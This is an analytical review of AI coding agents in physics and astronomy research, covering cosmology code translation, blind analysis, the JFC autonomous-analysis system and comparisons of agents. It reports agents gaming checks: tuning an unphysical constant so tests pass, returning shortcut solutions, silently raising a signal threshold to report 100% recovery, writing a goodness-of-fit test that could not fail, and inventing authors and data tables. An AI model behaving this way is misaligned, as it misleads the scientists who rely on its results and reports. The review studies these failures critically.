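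Σ²(μ) = [1 + f(2 + f)μ²] A + f²μ²(μ² − 1) B

where f is the rate at which structure grows, and A and B measure how far matter has moved. Across the line of sight, μ is 0 and the expression reduces to A. Along it, μ is 1, the second term vanishes and the first becomes (1 + f)²A. With f at about 0.7, a typical value for the redshift Nguyen tested, the damping along the line of sight is nearly three times as strong. Because μ sits inside an exponential, no finite table of coefficients can reproduce the effect exactly.

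Claude kept trying to make the table work by adjusting coefficients, adding angular terms and changing the integration rule, but each change improved one multipole and worsened another. The progress file kept it from repeating an attempt. But each entry described a sensible new attempt, and nothing in the file showed that they all shared a false assumption.

The reference code, CLASS-PT, already contained the answer. It has two branches, a simple one with equal damping in all directions and a more complex one with direction-dependent damping. Claude had mapped both in its first sessions, without being asked, and had picked the simple one. That choice was reasonable at the time because the complex branch also handles geometric distortions that the tests did not involve.

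At one point Nguyen told the agent that its architecture might be wrong and asked it to reconsider the structure instead of tuning coefficients. Claude reaffirmed its design and went back to tuning. According to Nguyen, the agent could not come up with the physical question that would have separated the two branches. A general request to think again gave it no reason to doubt one assumption more than another. When Nguyen mentioned direction-dependent damping, Claude recognised that it needed the second branch.

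The evidence for this episode is limited. A second classification, made from the development log without seeing the first, recorded the physics hint but not the failed request before it. Nguyen also never tried pointing Claude to the other branch without mentioning any physics, and says this might have worked.

Nguyen's redesign dropped the tables. The new code calculates the full P(k, μ) at a set of chosen angles, applies the right damping at each, and sums the results with weights to get each multipole. Claude wrote it in a single session. The errors fell from 8–86% to 1–2%, and four of the six multipoles were within 1% straight away.

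### A factor of 0.27

The two quadrupoles still failed, by 1–2% near the ripple. Claude traced the problem to the tree-level formula, which splits the spectrum into a smooth part and a ripple:

P_tree(k) = P_smooth(k) + e^(−Σ²k²) (1 + Σ²k²) P_ripple(k)

The exponential damps the ripple. The bracket cancels the first-order part of that damping, because the loop corrections already include it and it would otherwise be counted twice. For small x = Σ²k², e^(−x)(1 + x) is about 1 − x²/2, which has no term proportional to x.

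Claude put an adjustable number α into the bracket, making it (1 + αΣ²k²), and searched for the best value between 0 and 1. The original formula has α = 1. At α = 0.27, the worst error across all nine spectra fell below 1%. Every test passed, and Claude committed the change.

With that value the cancellation fails. For small x the factor becomes about 1 − 0.73x, so the code counts most of the first-order damping twice. The tree-level formula still used the same damping in every direction, which is too weak along the line of sight, and the extra damping presumably made up for part of the shortfall. The tuned value probably made the spectra without redshift distortions slightly worse but kept them within the tolerance, since they had been fine at α = 1 and were off by more than 1% at α = 0.

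The written protocol had prohibited fudge factors from the start. Claude did not flag α as a violation because it treated α as a free parameter in an existing physics formula. The theory does have free parameters, but each absorbs a specific physical effect, and α absorbed none. Schwartz had encountered the same problem when Claude adjusted parameters to make his plots agree.

Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the derivation, and whether Claude had copied it from CLASS-PT. Claude confirmed that α had no derivation and did not appear in CLASS-PT. Elsewhere in the paper, Nguyen credits the discovery to a test that set α to 0, which produced errors showing that α was masking a structural defect. The two accounts are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether the question or the test came first. The three-line fix moved the tree-level calculation inside the existing loop over angles so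 that it used the direction-dependent damping. All nine spectra then passed without any tuning, 50 minutes after Claude had introduced α.

An invented example shows how a wrong formula can pass any number of tests. Suppose a ripple of height 100 should shrink to 100 × e^(−s(1 + f)²), where s depends on the scale and f on the cosmology. An agent leaves out f, writes 100 × e^(−αs), and gets α = 2.89 by fitting it to test data from a universe with f = 0.7.

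| Cosmology | s | Correct height | Agent's height | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.7 (used for the fit) | 0.1 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 0% |
| f = 0.7 (used for the fit) | 0.5 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 0% |
| f = 0.5 | 0.1 | 79.9 | 74.9 | −6% |
| f = 0.5 | 0.5 | 32.5 | 23.6 | −27% |

Testing a thousand more values of s at f = 0.7 would still show agreement, because 2.89 is exactly (1 + 0.7)². Nguyen's tests likewise compared hundreds of wavenumbers, but α had been tuned at a single cosmology and redshift. The growth rate f and the displacements A and B all change with the cosmology, but the constant 0.27 does not.

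The argument that α would fail elsewhere is therefore sound, but Nguyen doesn't report how badly it would fail. It is also unclear why tests at several cosmologies, which Nguyen writes had been running since the project began, did not catch α. The errors may have stayed within the tolerance because the ripple is only a small part of the spectrum, or the tests at other cosmologies may not have covered the two quadrupoles. Either way, testing at several points helps only if the tests are sensitive to the part of the answer that is wrong.

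### What a reference code can detect

A test oracle works very well for transcription errors. Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine (2026), in *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks*, used much the same setup as Mishra-Sharma to translate 19,000 lines of Fortran into JAX. The program models how plants and soil exchange heat, water and carbon with the air. Agents translated one module at a time and tested each against the Fortran original. Joining the modules produced new errors, such as mismatched array shapes, that no module's own tests could have revealed.

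The Fortran code also could not be used to check derivatives, because it had none. After the translated model's outputs matched, Lahlou and colleagues still needed 46 sessions to fix 48 bugs in its derivatives, including one derivative that had reached about 10^145. They found the errors by changing each input slightly and measuring the effect on the output. The agents fixed 81% of the bugs at the first attempt, and the researchers estimate they spent 10 to 15 hours overseeing the work. CLAX-PT also needed corrections to its derivatives, but these came after its first release, so they are not among Nguyen's 15 issues.

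Tests can also miss an error if they cover only conditions where it has little effect. *Aether.jl* (Ho, 2026) describes a code for simulating gas and magnetic fields in space, which Ho built with coding agents in July and August. In one session, an agent added a published correction for a known inaccuracy in slow flows but left out a pressure term, which cancelled the correction. The code still passed the standard shock-wave tests, because shocks involve gas moving faster than sound and hardly exercise a correction for slow flow. Only a line-by-line comparison with the original paper revealed the mistake. The finished code's test suite includes a vortex at a tenth and a hundredth of the speed of sound, and the scaled rate of energy loss should be the same at both speeds. Without the correction, the peak rate is 32% higher in the slower flow, so a test of this kind can expose the error.

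An agent that can edit the tests can also pass by changing them. Ho warns that an agent can widen a tolerance while breaking the physics, so Ho lets agents write the tests but personally approves every tolerance. In Nguyen's project, the agent changed how one test measured the hexadecapole's error. The change was sensible, because the curve crosses zero and a percentage error becomes very large there, but it shows why someone else should approve such edits. By the new measure, the largest error is 1.43%, slightly more than the roughly 1% accuracy Nguyen claims for the whole module.

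A program can match the reference answer exactly without doing the calculation. Linghu and Wang (2026), in *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, gave 290 equation-solving tasks to GPT-5.2 in Codex, five times each. Benchmark builders often make such tasks by choosing a solution first and deriving the problem from it, so an agent can sometimes work backwards to the solution. Of the 1,162 runs that passed, 125 returned a solution recovered this way, although five of those had also run a solver and then discarded its answer. Linghu and Wang identified these runs by tracing each program's output back to the computation that produced it. When a program was too tangled to read, they ran it again on changed data to see whether its output changed as a real solver's would.

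The instructions did not forbid the shortcut at first. After Linghu and Wang banned it, every program that passed had solved its equation. Of the 125 programs that had previously taken the shortcut, 107 passed this way. Their ban worked better than Nguyen's, perhaps because an agent can easily tell whether it is evaluating a known solution but must understand the theory to tell whether a number is a fudge factor.

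A more explicit rule may help. In *gyaradax*, Galletti, Volkmann and Brandstetter (2026) used GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 to rewrite a simulation of turbulence in fusion plasmas. Their prompt forbade "normalization sweeps to force test passes" and any constant that the agent had not derived from the source code or from physical constants. This wording comes much closer to describing a search for the best α. The prompt also required the agent to stop for approval after each phase, which is a clear case of gated delegation.

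Turbulence limits how closely a new code can be checked against a reference code, because two runs of the same code drift apart as tiny rounding errors grow. Galletti and colleagues therefore compared averages. Over 46 cases, the mean heat flow was 90.9 in the new code and 91.3 in the old one, although individual cases differed more. Averages can agree because errors cancel, so the researchers also tested the new code on a problem with a known formula, which it matched to 0.1%. Unlike the comparison with the old code, this test does not inherit the old code's bugs.

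References and problem statements sometimes contain mistakes. Linghu and Wang found a sign error in one of their own tasks during an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. When the agent could not see the reference solution, its programs solved the equation as stated and failed the test. When it could see the solution, its programs instead solved the equation that the solution satisfied, and passed. An agent that can see the expected answer may therefore work around a mistake instead of reporting it.

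Errors are even harder to notice without any comparison. *FUSION* (2026), a paper on agents that run nuclear-physics programs, gives an example in which a general-purpose assistant used the wrong convention for radii in an input file. Every radius was 22% too large, but the program still printed a smooth, plausible curve with no warning.

Barnes (2026) points out in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* that a passing unit test does not prove that incorrect code would fail it. Scientists can check this by breaking the code on purpose, for instance by changing a "less than" to a "greater than", and seeing whether a test fails. Barnes thinks this is especially important when one agent writes both the code and its tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) adds the more basic precaution of checking that the code an agent submits is the version that passed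 the tests.

### Supervision or a better model?

Nguyen says three practices were critical for catching what the oracle missed: testing at varied parameters, keeping a shared log that reveals stalled work, and explicitly banning unphysical patches. But testing at varied parameters did not catch 0.27, the log grew through 33 stalled sessions, and the agent broke the ban without noticing. The physicist recognised the problem each time, though the practices may have made that easier.

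Nguyen proposes stricter versions of these rules that would rely less on someone happening to notice a problem. Before each commit, a program could set every tuned number to a limiting value and rerun the tests. The agent would have to state which physical quantity each new parameter represents. Nguyen also adopted a rule that a human must review the work after about 5 to 10 sessions without steady improvement, and estimates that this would have exposed the wrong structure at about session 30 instead of session 56. These rules look better than the originals, but the main evidence for them is the probe that set α to 0, a one-off check that was not automated.

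One project can't establish the larger claim that the design of the supervision, rather than the model's capability, was the main factor in whether the output could be trusted. Nguyen did not repeat the work with a stronger model or with looser supervision, so the effect of either is unknown. The three decisive interventions could equally be evidence about capability, because a model that checked what 0.27 meant would not have needed a physicist to ask.

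Other projects provide mixed evidence. When Linghu and Wang changed the prompt but kept the same model, the share of runs that actually solved the equation rose from 71.5% to 78.4%. Galletti and colleagues, however, got unreasonable results from several attempts with Gemini 3.1 Pro before GPT-5.3 Codex completed the core of their translation. Ho used a more elaborate system than Nguyen's, with written designs, rulebooks and reviews by a second model, but still had to steer or correct the agent, or undo its work, in 40 of 60 sessions. The main problem was the physics or the numerical method in 12 of those sessions. More often it was the software's structure, which the agents tended to overcomplicate.

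Nguyen acknowledges other limits of the study. The supervisor stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the record contains no case in which the physicist's hunch was wrong and the agent was right. No second person reviewed the classification. The session transcripts had been deleted by the time of the audit, so the project's cost could not be calculated. Nguyen recommends publishing a supervision log with any software that an agent helped to write. The log published for CLAX-PT at least lets other cosmologists dispute the classification row by row.

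## Case reports from experimental physics and astronomy data

Scientists can't check an experimental result against a reference code that gives the right answer for any input. At best, they can compare it with an earlier measurement of the same quantity, and an analyst who knows the earlier value may bias the new result towards it. Particle physicists had a safeguard against this bias decades before they had AI agents.

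### Hiding the answer

Most particle-physics measurements go through the same stages. The analysts choose a process to measure and read how others have measured it. They use simulated collisions to design cuts, which are rules for choosing which recorded collisions to keep. They estimate the background (other processes that pass the same cuts) and the systematic uncertainties, which come from sources such as a miscalibrated detector and don't shrink with more data. Finally, they fit the real data and extract a number. Every stage involves choices, which are hard to make fairly when the analysts can see the result. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the usual mistake. Analysts compare their result with the accepted one, look for a bug if the two disagree, and usually find one. They stop looking once the results agree, so any bug that pushed their result towards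 the accepted value stays in.

Blinding prevents this by hiding the data that contain the answer. In the "hidden signal box" technique, reviewed in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, analysts cannot see collisions in the region where the signal should appear until they have fixed the cuts and background estimates. The experiment proposal *A Direct Detection Search for Hidden Sector New Particles* (2021) considers another option, tuning the method on a small fraction of the data and then applying it unchanged to the full set. *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (2021) gives the Higgs boson discovery as the classic case, because the physicists formally approved their selection before they examined the signal region.

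According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), blind analysis entered the field when Luis Alvarez looked at a claimed discovery of free quarks. The analysis involved several corrections and decisions about which runs to accept. Alvarez suggested doing it blind, and the group published no further results on free quarks. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) objects that blinding can severely hinder the search for systematic errors and may solve a problem that doesn't exist.

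### A physicist at every step

In March 2026 Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI*, reported a measurement in which agents wrote all the code and physicists reviewed each iteration. The data came from ALEPH, a detector at CERN's old electron–positron collider, LEP. The quantity was thrust, which describes how closely the debris of a collision follows a single line:

T = max over n of ( Σ |p · n| / Σ |p| )

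Here p is the momentum of each particle and n is a unit vector. Two narrow jets flying apart give a thrust close to 1, and particles spread evenly in all directions give 1/2.

The physicists used Claude Code or Codex, whichever they preferred, and do not say which model versions. At the start of each session, they gave the agent the published ALEPH thrust paper, older analysis programs, internal notes on the data format, and the data. Their prompts set a physics goal and a criterion for accepting the work. One criterion concerned unfolding, the step that corrects for the detector's blurring. The agent had to blur its corrected curve again and reproduce what the detector had recorded. The blurring is strong, moving about two-thirds of simulated events into a different thrust bin.

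A physicist had to approve the event selection, the unfolding settings, the method for combining uncertainties, the final figures and the interpretation. Physicists also compared the number of collisions that survived each cut with ALEPH's published counts and checked the angular distributions for signs of detector problems. They found an excess at certain angles and traced it to one region of the detector before continuing.

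The final curve, from 1.33 million selected collisions, agrees well with ALEPH's 2004 result for thrust between 0.62 and 0.99, and differs most in the highest bin. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents had the 2004 paper, including its result, from the beginning. Badea and colleagues write that correcting for photons radiated before the collision brings the curve into good agreement with the published one. There is good reason for this correction, since ALEPH's own analyses also made it. Still, people who check their work against a known curve have less reason to keep looking for errors once the curves match.

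The agents also drafted most of the paper. The physicists reviewed its captions, tables and interpretive statements, but some inconsistencies remained. The text describes the total uncertainty as a combination of seven components, but the formula below it has six. The missing component comes from the limited number of simulated events and, according to the paper, is larger than the data's statistical error in every bin. Two passages are also inconsistent about whether a software routine already accounts for it. The plotted band may well include this component, but readers can't tell from the formula.

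Badea and colleagues report that scripts, outputs and text changed so quickly that keeping them consistent took constant effort. They also found that they had never written down some of their expectations for the agent to follow, such as which bin widths are sensible. They now want to turn such expert knowledge into code that checks the work. In their July talk, *Using Agentic AI Without Losing the Physics*, Badea and Bossi (2026) still treated expert judgment as central and warned against results that only look plausible.

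### One prompt and one approval

*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes most of the human review. The system, Just Furnish Context (JFC), runs in Claude Code. Agents carry the analysis from a prompt to a single human approval, which makes this an unusually pure case of gated delegation. The main results in the June 2026 revision of the paper, first posted in March, come from Claude Opus 4.8.

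An orchestrator agent manages the work. It never writes analysis code or reads full data files, and it starts a fresh subagent for each job, with only the files that the job needs. Each phase has to leave a written document on disk and pass a review before the next one begins. Agents can add to a shared progress file but cannot rewrite it. The sequence runs as follows:

1. In the strategy phase, an agent surveys two or three published analyses, proposes cuts, lists backgrounds and uncertainties, and defines which data to hide.
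2. It explores the samples, checking their quality and ranking the variables that might be useful.
3. It applies the cuts, estimates the background, and tests whether the method recovers known answers from simulated data.
4. It builds the statistical model and fits made-up data that match the expectation exactly, then adds an artificial signal to see whether the fit finds it. Other agents write and typeset the first full report.
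5. It runs the whole analysis on a random 10% of the hidden data and compares the outcome with the expectation.
6. The system stops. A person receives the 10% results, a summary of the report and the reviews, and a seven-item checklist, and can approve, request changes or halt.
7. After approval, an agent analyses all the data and compares the result with the two earlier stages.
8. Agents produce the final figures and report.

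Six kinds of reviewer take part, though not all at every phase. The physics reviewer sees only the original prompt and the document under review, so it judges the work as an outside referee would. The critical reviewer goes through the full methodology line by line and must also identify what a competing group would have that this analysis lacks. A constructive reviewer suggests improvements, and two more check the typesetting and the references. The plot validator uses code to check figures and numbers, and automatically raises a red flag for negative event counts, efficiencies above 1 and fits that failed to converge. An arbiter agent then weighs the reviews and decides whether the phase passes, needs another round or requires a human, but it cannot downgrade a red flag.

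Besides the prompt, the system gives the agents a description of how an analysis proceeds and the field's conventions. For the ALEPH measurements, it also gives them a searchable library of the experiment's papers. The prompt for one jet measurement is only a few sentences long. The Higgs prompt is much longer and specifies an event category, the method for estimating one background and the size of one uncertainty. Moreno and colleagues describe all the prompts as stating only the goal and the location of the data, but the Higgs prompt includes more than that.

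The blinding also has gaps. It depends on a standing instruction not to touch the hidden data before approval, and the paper describes no lock on the files. The agents also have to read earlier analyses of the same quantity, so they can learn the accepted answer at the start. In the November study *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), an agent rebuilt a published collider analysis, and the researchers at least told it not to use the published numbers as tuning targets.

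By the standard in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), analysts who use early data to define their method must leave those data out of the final result to call it fully blind. JFC's final fit uses the complete dataset, including the 10% sample. That is harmless if the sample only confirms that the analysis works, but a person at the gate may request changes after seeing it.

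### Nine values and their error bars

Each analysis took about ten hours, on a subscription costing about $200 a month. Moreno and colleagues compared nine of the resulting numbers with published ones, using the pull:

pull = (measured value − reference value) / uncertainty

The uncertainty here is the square root of the sum of the squares of both error bars. A pull of 2 means that the two values differ by two standard deviations, and eight of the nine pulls fell within that range. The last column below, calculated from the same figures, shows how much wider the agents' error bars were.

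| Quantity | Published | Agents | Pull | Agents' error ÷ published error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z boson mass (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | −0.6 | 13 |
| Z boson width (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | −3.4 | 2.9 |
| Peak rate of Z decays to hadrons (nb) | 41.559 ± 0.058 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | +1.3 | 12 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | −0.7 | 21 |
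| Share of those decays that produce b quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | −0.1 | 16 |
| Forward–backward asymmetry of b quarks | 0.0927 ± 0.0052 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | −0.9 | 4.9 |
| Weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | +0.8 | 5.2 |
| Strong coupling | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | −0.6 | 22 |
| Higgs decays to taus, relative to prediction | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 | 2.8 |

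A small pull can mislead when the uncertainty is wide, as in the Higgs row. The difference is 0.19 and the combined uncertainty is √(1.13² + 0.41²) = 1.20, so the pull is 0.16. Any result between −1.39 and 3.41 would have stayed within two standard deviations. Even a result of zero, meaning no sign of the decay, would have had a pull of only −0.8. Moreno and colleagues make the same point about this value and about the strong coupling, where the pull is small despite a real offset of almost 10% because the error bar is wide.

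The same caution applies to most of the table. The agents' Z mass is off by eight times ALEPH's published uncertainty, yet its pull is only −0.6 because the agents' error bar is so wide. Only two of the agents' error bars were within a factor of three of the published ones, and one of those was for the Z width, the one value that disagreed. The two largest ratios of the agents' uncertainty to the published one are slightly misleading, because they compare one experiment with averages of several. Wide error bars are appropriate if the agents could not do better with public data, which lack many of the original calibrations. But they make agreement on eight of nine values weak evidence that the agents can measure precisely.

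The project's timing records show a period of human review and further iteration after the approval gate, so these were not produced entirely unattended either.

### A correction made after the data were open

The most instructive fault affected the Higgs value, which the first fit to the full data put at 0.34 ± 1.20. The fit had let the size of one background, pairs of top quarks, vary by an arbitrary 35% around the simulated amount. The agent had measured this background directly in a separate sample of collisions rich in top quarks, but had not used the measurement in the fit. When it did, the top-quark background came out at 65% of the simulated amount and the Higgs value rose to 1.20 ± 1.13, close to the prediction of 1 and the published 1.01.

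The new method is better because it replaces an arbitrary range with a measurement. The change wasn't needed for agreement, since the first value had a pull of only −0.5. But the agent made the change when it could already see the answer, which blinding is meant to prevent. Moreno and colleagues report that the agent found the problem itself, but they don't say what prompted it to look. Nobody can know whether it would have looked as hard if the first fit had given 1.20.

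*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* states a strict rule that an analysis is fully blind only if the collaboration accepts the result after unblinding without changing any step. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* records a looser, unwritten rule that analysts may change something if people would think them stupid not to. Using an arbitrary range when a measurement was available is arguably such a case. The corrected value may be the right one to publish, but its closeness to 1.01 no longer counts as independent support for the method. Moreno and colleagues give both values in their main text. The short letter that the agents wrote about the analysis gives only the corrected one and describes it as landing "directly on" the published result.

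The episode also shows the limits of the gate. A person approved an analysis that still had the flaw, although the first item on the checklist is whether the background model has passed its tests. Rebuilding the statistical model in separate software reproduced the corrected fit almost exactly, but that confirms only the calculation, not the choice of inputs. The problem surfaced only after the data were unblinded, although the 10% stage was supposed to help catch such errors earlier. This gives some support to the complaint that blinding delays the discovery of errors.

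### What the automated reviewers caught, and what stayed

The Higgs analysis also had a faulty test of whether the model fitted the data. This kind of test gives a p-value, the chance of a mismatch at least this large if the model is correct, so a very small value suggests a poor fit. The agent wrote its own test, which contained a mistake and gave every fit a nearly perfect value of about 0.99. It later switched to a standard test, which gave 0.065, a narrow pass. Like Schwartz's check with resummation switched off, the first test could not have failed. The paper's list of red flags would not have caught the mistake, because it covers suspiciously bad fits. Running the test on a deliberately wrong model would have exposed it.

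Automated review caught an overstated claim about the Lund jet plane, a map of how the particles in a jet split, plotted by angle and sideways momentum. Moreno and colleagues knew of no earlier measurement of it in electron–positron collisions. In the first draft, the agents claimed that the data excluded the standard simulation programs "at high significance". The reviewers traced this to an oversimplified treatment of uncertainties that affect many bins together, and forced a revision. In the final version, the data are still 9–18% above the simulations, but most of the gap is in the overall number of splittings, and the agents no longer claim to exclude any of the programs. Without review, the overstatement could easily have survived, because there was no earlier measurement to compare with the result.

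The Higgs letter still contains a smaller overstatement. It attributes the wide error bar to the use of one decay channel and part of the data "rather than" the method. But the published result, which has an error of 0.41, comes from the same channel. Moreno and colleagues calculated that with the full data, more simulation and systematic uncertainties as small as the original experiment's, the expected error would fall only to about 0.65. They attribute the remaining gap to the method and design of the analysis.

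In other cases the agents described a problem correctly but did not fix it, as with the Z width. Physicists measure this width by counting collisions at several energies and seeing how quickly the rate falls on either side of the peak. If the cuts lose a larger share of collisions away from the peak, the curve looks too narrow. In its report, the agent attributes the error to an imperfect correction for this effect, but the value is still 3.4 standard deviations low. Moreno and colleagues say the agents' most characteristic trait is diagnosing a problem correctly and putting off the fix. Some fixes would have required a sub-analysis as large as the original, and the framework cannot force an agent to do one. The agent did disclose the problem in its report, whereas the problem with Schwartz's uncertainty band was not disclosed.

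### A team of agents in astronomy

*AI Agents as a Research Team* (Gebran and Bentley, 2026) describes a stellar spectroscopy project from October 2026 that used an orchestrator and eight specialist agents on Grok Bot, a platform that runs on xAI's Grok models. The agents built a neural network that predicts a star's spectrum from nine properties, including its temperature and the abundances of five elements. They trained and tested it only on synthetic spectra.

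The astronomers, Gebran and Bentley, chose the question and the nine inputs, and supplied 216,651 spectra along with earlier notebooks. They approved each milestone before the specialist agents began, gave separate permission for training, and decided what went into the paper. The agents chose the network's design and did the calculations, figures and drafting. The astronomers say that "light final approval" would understate their role.

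The agents' best catch was a mismatch in scalers, the numbers that put inputs such as temperature and abundance on a common scale before they enter the network. If the scalers differ between training and testing, the network in effect receives inputs that describe a different star. A first test gave an average brightness error of about 0.024, on a scale where the star's smooth background light is 1. The coding agent and a critic agent found that the test had used the wrong scalers, and with the right ones the error fell to 0.0037. The two sets of scalers also differed in numerical precision, so the mismatch may not explain the whole improvement.

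The magnesium result was less conclusive. More magnesium should normally make its absorption lines deeper, but in the network's output for one cool star, the lines became shallower again at the highest abundance. The agents flagged this, and the critic objected to presenting the plot as evidence of sound physics. Gebran and Bentley kept the plot and added a warning. Settling the question would require a few more spectra from SYNSPEC, the program that generated the training data, but nobody calculated them.

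The agents chose between five network designs by comparing them on 256 spectra from the test set, which should have stayed unseen until the end. The paper acknowledges this. The chosen design had less than half the error of any other, so a slight bias would hardly affect the choice. But a wider network of the same kind did three times worse, which suggests unequal training more than a bad design. The records don't show whether all five were trained the same way.

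The study provides limited evidence about how agents behave. Its account of the collaboration comes from a summary that the orchestrator, itself an agent, wrote afterwards without the conversation logs, so it relies mainly on an agent's report of its own team's conduct. The paper acknowledges this limitation. It estimates that the work from analysis to first draft took less than a week, but the researchers measured neither their own hours nor those of a comparison team. The case adds an example of agents finding a real error in their own pipeline, and it shows how little anyone can verify later if the logs are gone.

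### Who checks the output

Moreno and colleagues argue that experimental particle physicists underestimate what agents can do. Their case is strong when it comes to producing an analysis. In about ten hours, Opus 4.8 designed a selection, handled the uncertainties, fitted the data and wrote a report that, "at a cursory expert review", resembles a junior graduate student's. Anthropic has since released stronger models. However, each analysis was run only once, except for the Higgs measurement, which was rerun with two other models. Moreno and colleagues also note that no agent reliably beat a physicist working with an agent on Collider-Bench, a test of reproducing published searches.

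However, the paper also warns that human verification "cannot be shortcut", and that an analysis with a hidden error may be more dangerous than none because it inspires unearned confidence. The two positions are compatible, since one is about producing results and the other about trusting them, but together they weaken the promise of compressing years of work into days. JFC aims for reports of 50 to 100 pages, so the six main analyses would come to 300 to 600 pages, plus the code. The researchers examined two of the six closely and say that they have not vetted the others to the standard of their own published work. If the people who built the system could not check everything, a collaboration with hundreds of such reports would have to be very selective.

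In *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (September 2026), Menzo, Fleming and colleagues propose a way to reduce how much of an agent's work people must check. They argue for a design and report no experiment. They sort 31 systems by how much freedom the agent has, and put both JFC and the ALEPH thrust project in the freest class, where agents write much of the scientific code from scratch and someone must validate it every time. Under their proposal, experts would test the stable parts of an analysis once and publish each as a versioned tool. The agent would choose and combine the tools, and people would only need to check that it had chosen, set up and combined them correctly. Agents would still write their own code for new or unsettled methods.

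Tools that work separately may still be incompatible, for instance because they use different units or rely on approximations that hold under different conditions. Menzo and colleagues suggest attaching a "scientific contract" to each tool, a machine-readable statement of its assumptions and guarantees, so that a program can flag a mismatch before the agent combines two tools. Nobody has yet built a shared system of this kind for agents in the field.

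JFC's faults suggest that the proposal would help with some problems more than others. A tested goodness-of-fit routine would have prevented the run of near-perfect scores, but it would not have led the agent to use its own measurement of the top-quark background or to go back and correct the Z width. Menzo and colleagues accept that a correctly formed request to a tool can still make no physical sense, and they leave people to judge how the tools fit together.

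## Comparisons: the same analysis given to different agents or run again

In most of the cases so far, one agent did a project once. These cases can't show whether another agent, or the same agent run again, would have made the same choices. To test that, researchers have to give the same data and instructions to different agents, or to the same agent more than once.

### Two agents and one set of instructions

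Astronomers look for merging black holes by matched filtering. They slide a predicted waveform, called a template, along the detector's output and measure how strongly the two match as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (May 2026), Inguglia gave Claude Code and Codex the same written instructions for testing such a search. Each agent had to measure the background noise, build a bank of templates, hide 100 simulated signals in simulated noise from the planned Einstein Telescope, and count how many the search recovered with an SNR above 8. It then had to plot the results, get other models to write them up as a paper, and file a report on its own work.

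In the first run, the signals were unrealistically loud, with an average SNR of about 299, and both agents recovered all 100. They also built almost identical template banks, of 3,399 and 3,396 templates. The instructions set a target of fewer than 1,000 but also required a low starting frequency that makes a larger bank necessary.

The agents handled three mismatches between the instructions and the computer differently. The instructions included an option that the installed software did not have, numbered the signal files from 1 when the files started at 0, and led to a noise file with a header that the next step could not read. Claude Code fixed all three and carried on without reporting them. Codex reported each one, patched the script and restarted that stage.

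| First run | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Silent deviations | 3 | 0 |
| Reported corrections | 0 | 3 |
| Restarts | 0 | 3 |
| Unrequested optimisations | 0 | 1 |
| Steps completed | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Running time | 3.4 minutes | 15.9 minutes |

The optimisation was sensible, because Codex had found that its script was regenerating every template for every signal, which meant 339,600 waveforms when 3,396 were enough. Inguglia counts no human interventions for either agent, although Codex first asked whether to run, summarise or review the instructions and started only when told to proceed.

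For the second run, Inguglia asked both agents to rescale the signals to SNRs between 7 and 50. The detection threshold stayed at 8, so the faintest signals would test the search near that threshold. Claude Code raised the minimum SNR to 8 without reporting the change and found all 100 signals. Codex kept the minimum at 7 and found 99, missing one signal whose SNR came out at 7.97.

If an agent spreads the SNRs of 100 signals evenly between 7 and 50, only two or three will fall below 8. Noise shifts the recovered values by about 1, so some of those will cross the threshold anyway. Claude Code removed these informative cases. Inguglia describes its 100% as guaranteed by construction, which is very nearly right. (Noise could still push a signal of 8.1 below the threshold, but the weakest one Claude Code recovered had an SNR of 9.23.) A difference of one signal in 100 does not show which search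 is better. But Claude Code's figure comes from an easier test than the one requested, and someone who saw only the 100% would not know that.

Inguglia treats this as two readings of an ambiguous instruction and notes that neither agent asked which was meant. But a range of 7 to 50 seems clear enough, and Claude Code's change fits the definition of a silent deviation.

The manuscripts differed too. Claude Code's, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, had equations and a physical discussion, but they also listed invented authors with obvious placeholder names, such as "A. N. Author", and real institutions, including the University of Birmingham. A table of black-hole masses that the pipeline had never recorded is more worrying, because it looks like data. The first manuscript also wrongly says the simulated signals had masses of 40–100 and 20–60 times the mass of the Sun. Those were the ranges for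 the templates, while the signals' ranges were 50–80 and 20–50. Codex's manuscripts, written by GPT-5.2, were three-page notes without invented authors or masses.

Inguglia sees a trade-off between speed and auditability. Claude Code's approach suits a scientist who trusts the agent and finds restarts burdensome, while Codex's suits one who has to verify each step. The trade-off is weaker than it appears from the running times, because most of Codex's extra 12 minutes went on restarts, and an agent could correct a file number in place and still log the change. In the second run, with the mismatches already resolved, Codex took 6.0 minutes and Claude Code 3.5. Inguglia advises stating limits as hard constraints and requiring the agent to list every deviation in its final report.

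The study covers only one deliberately simple pipeline and two runs, so it doesn't establish that Claude Code generally hides changes and Codex reports them. Each agent also used its own company's models, so the behaviour could come from the model or from the harness. Inguglia names the models that wrote the manuscripts but not the ones that drove the agents. The counts of deviations come partly from the agents' own reports. Inguglia presents the findings as hypotheses for larger tests.

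### One run per model

Moreno and colleagues compared three models on the CMS Higgs measurement, giving GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Fable 5 the same prompt and JFC framework that Claude Opus 4.8 had used. Opus 4.8 had found 1.20 ± 1.13 times the predicted rate. The Codex run also gave a value near or somewhat above 1, while Fable 5 found a negative value, meaning slightly fewer collisions than the background alone should produce. All three results were compatible with the prediction to within roughly one error bar.

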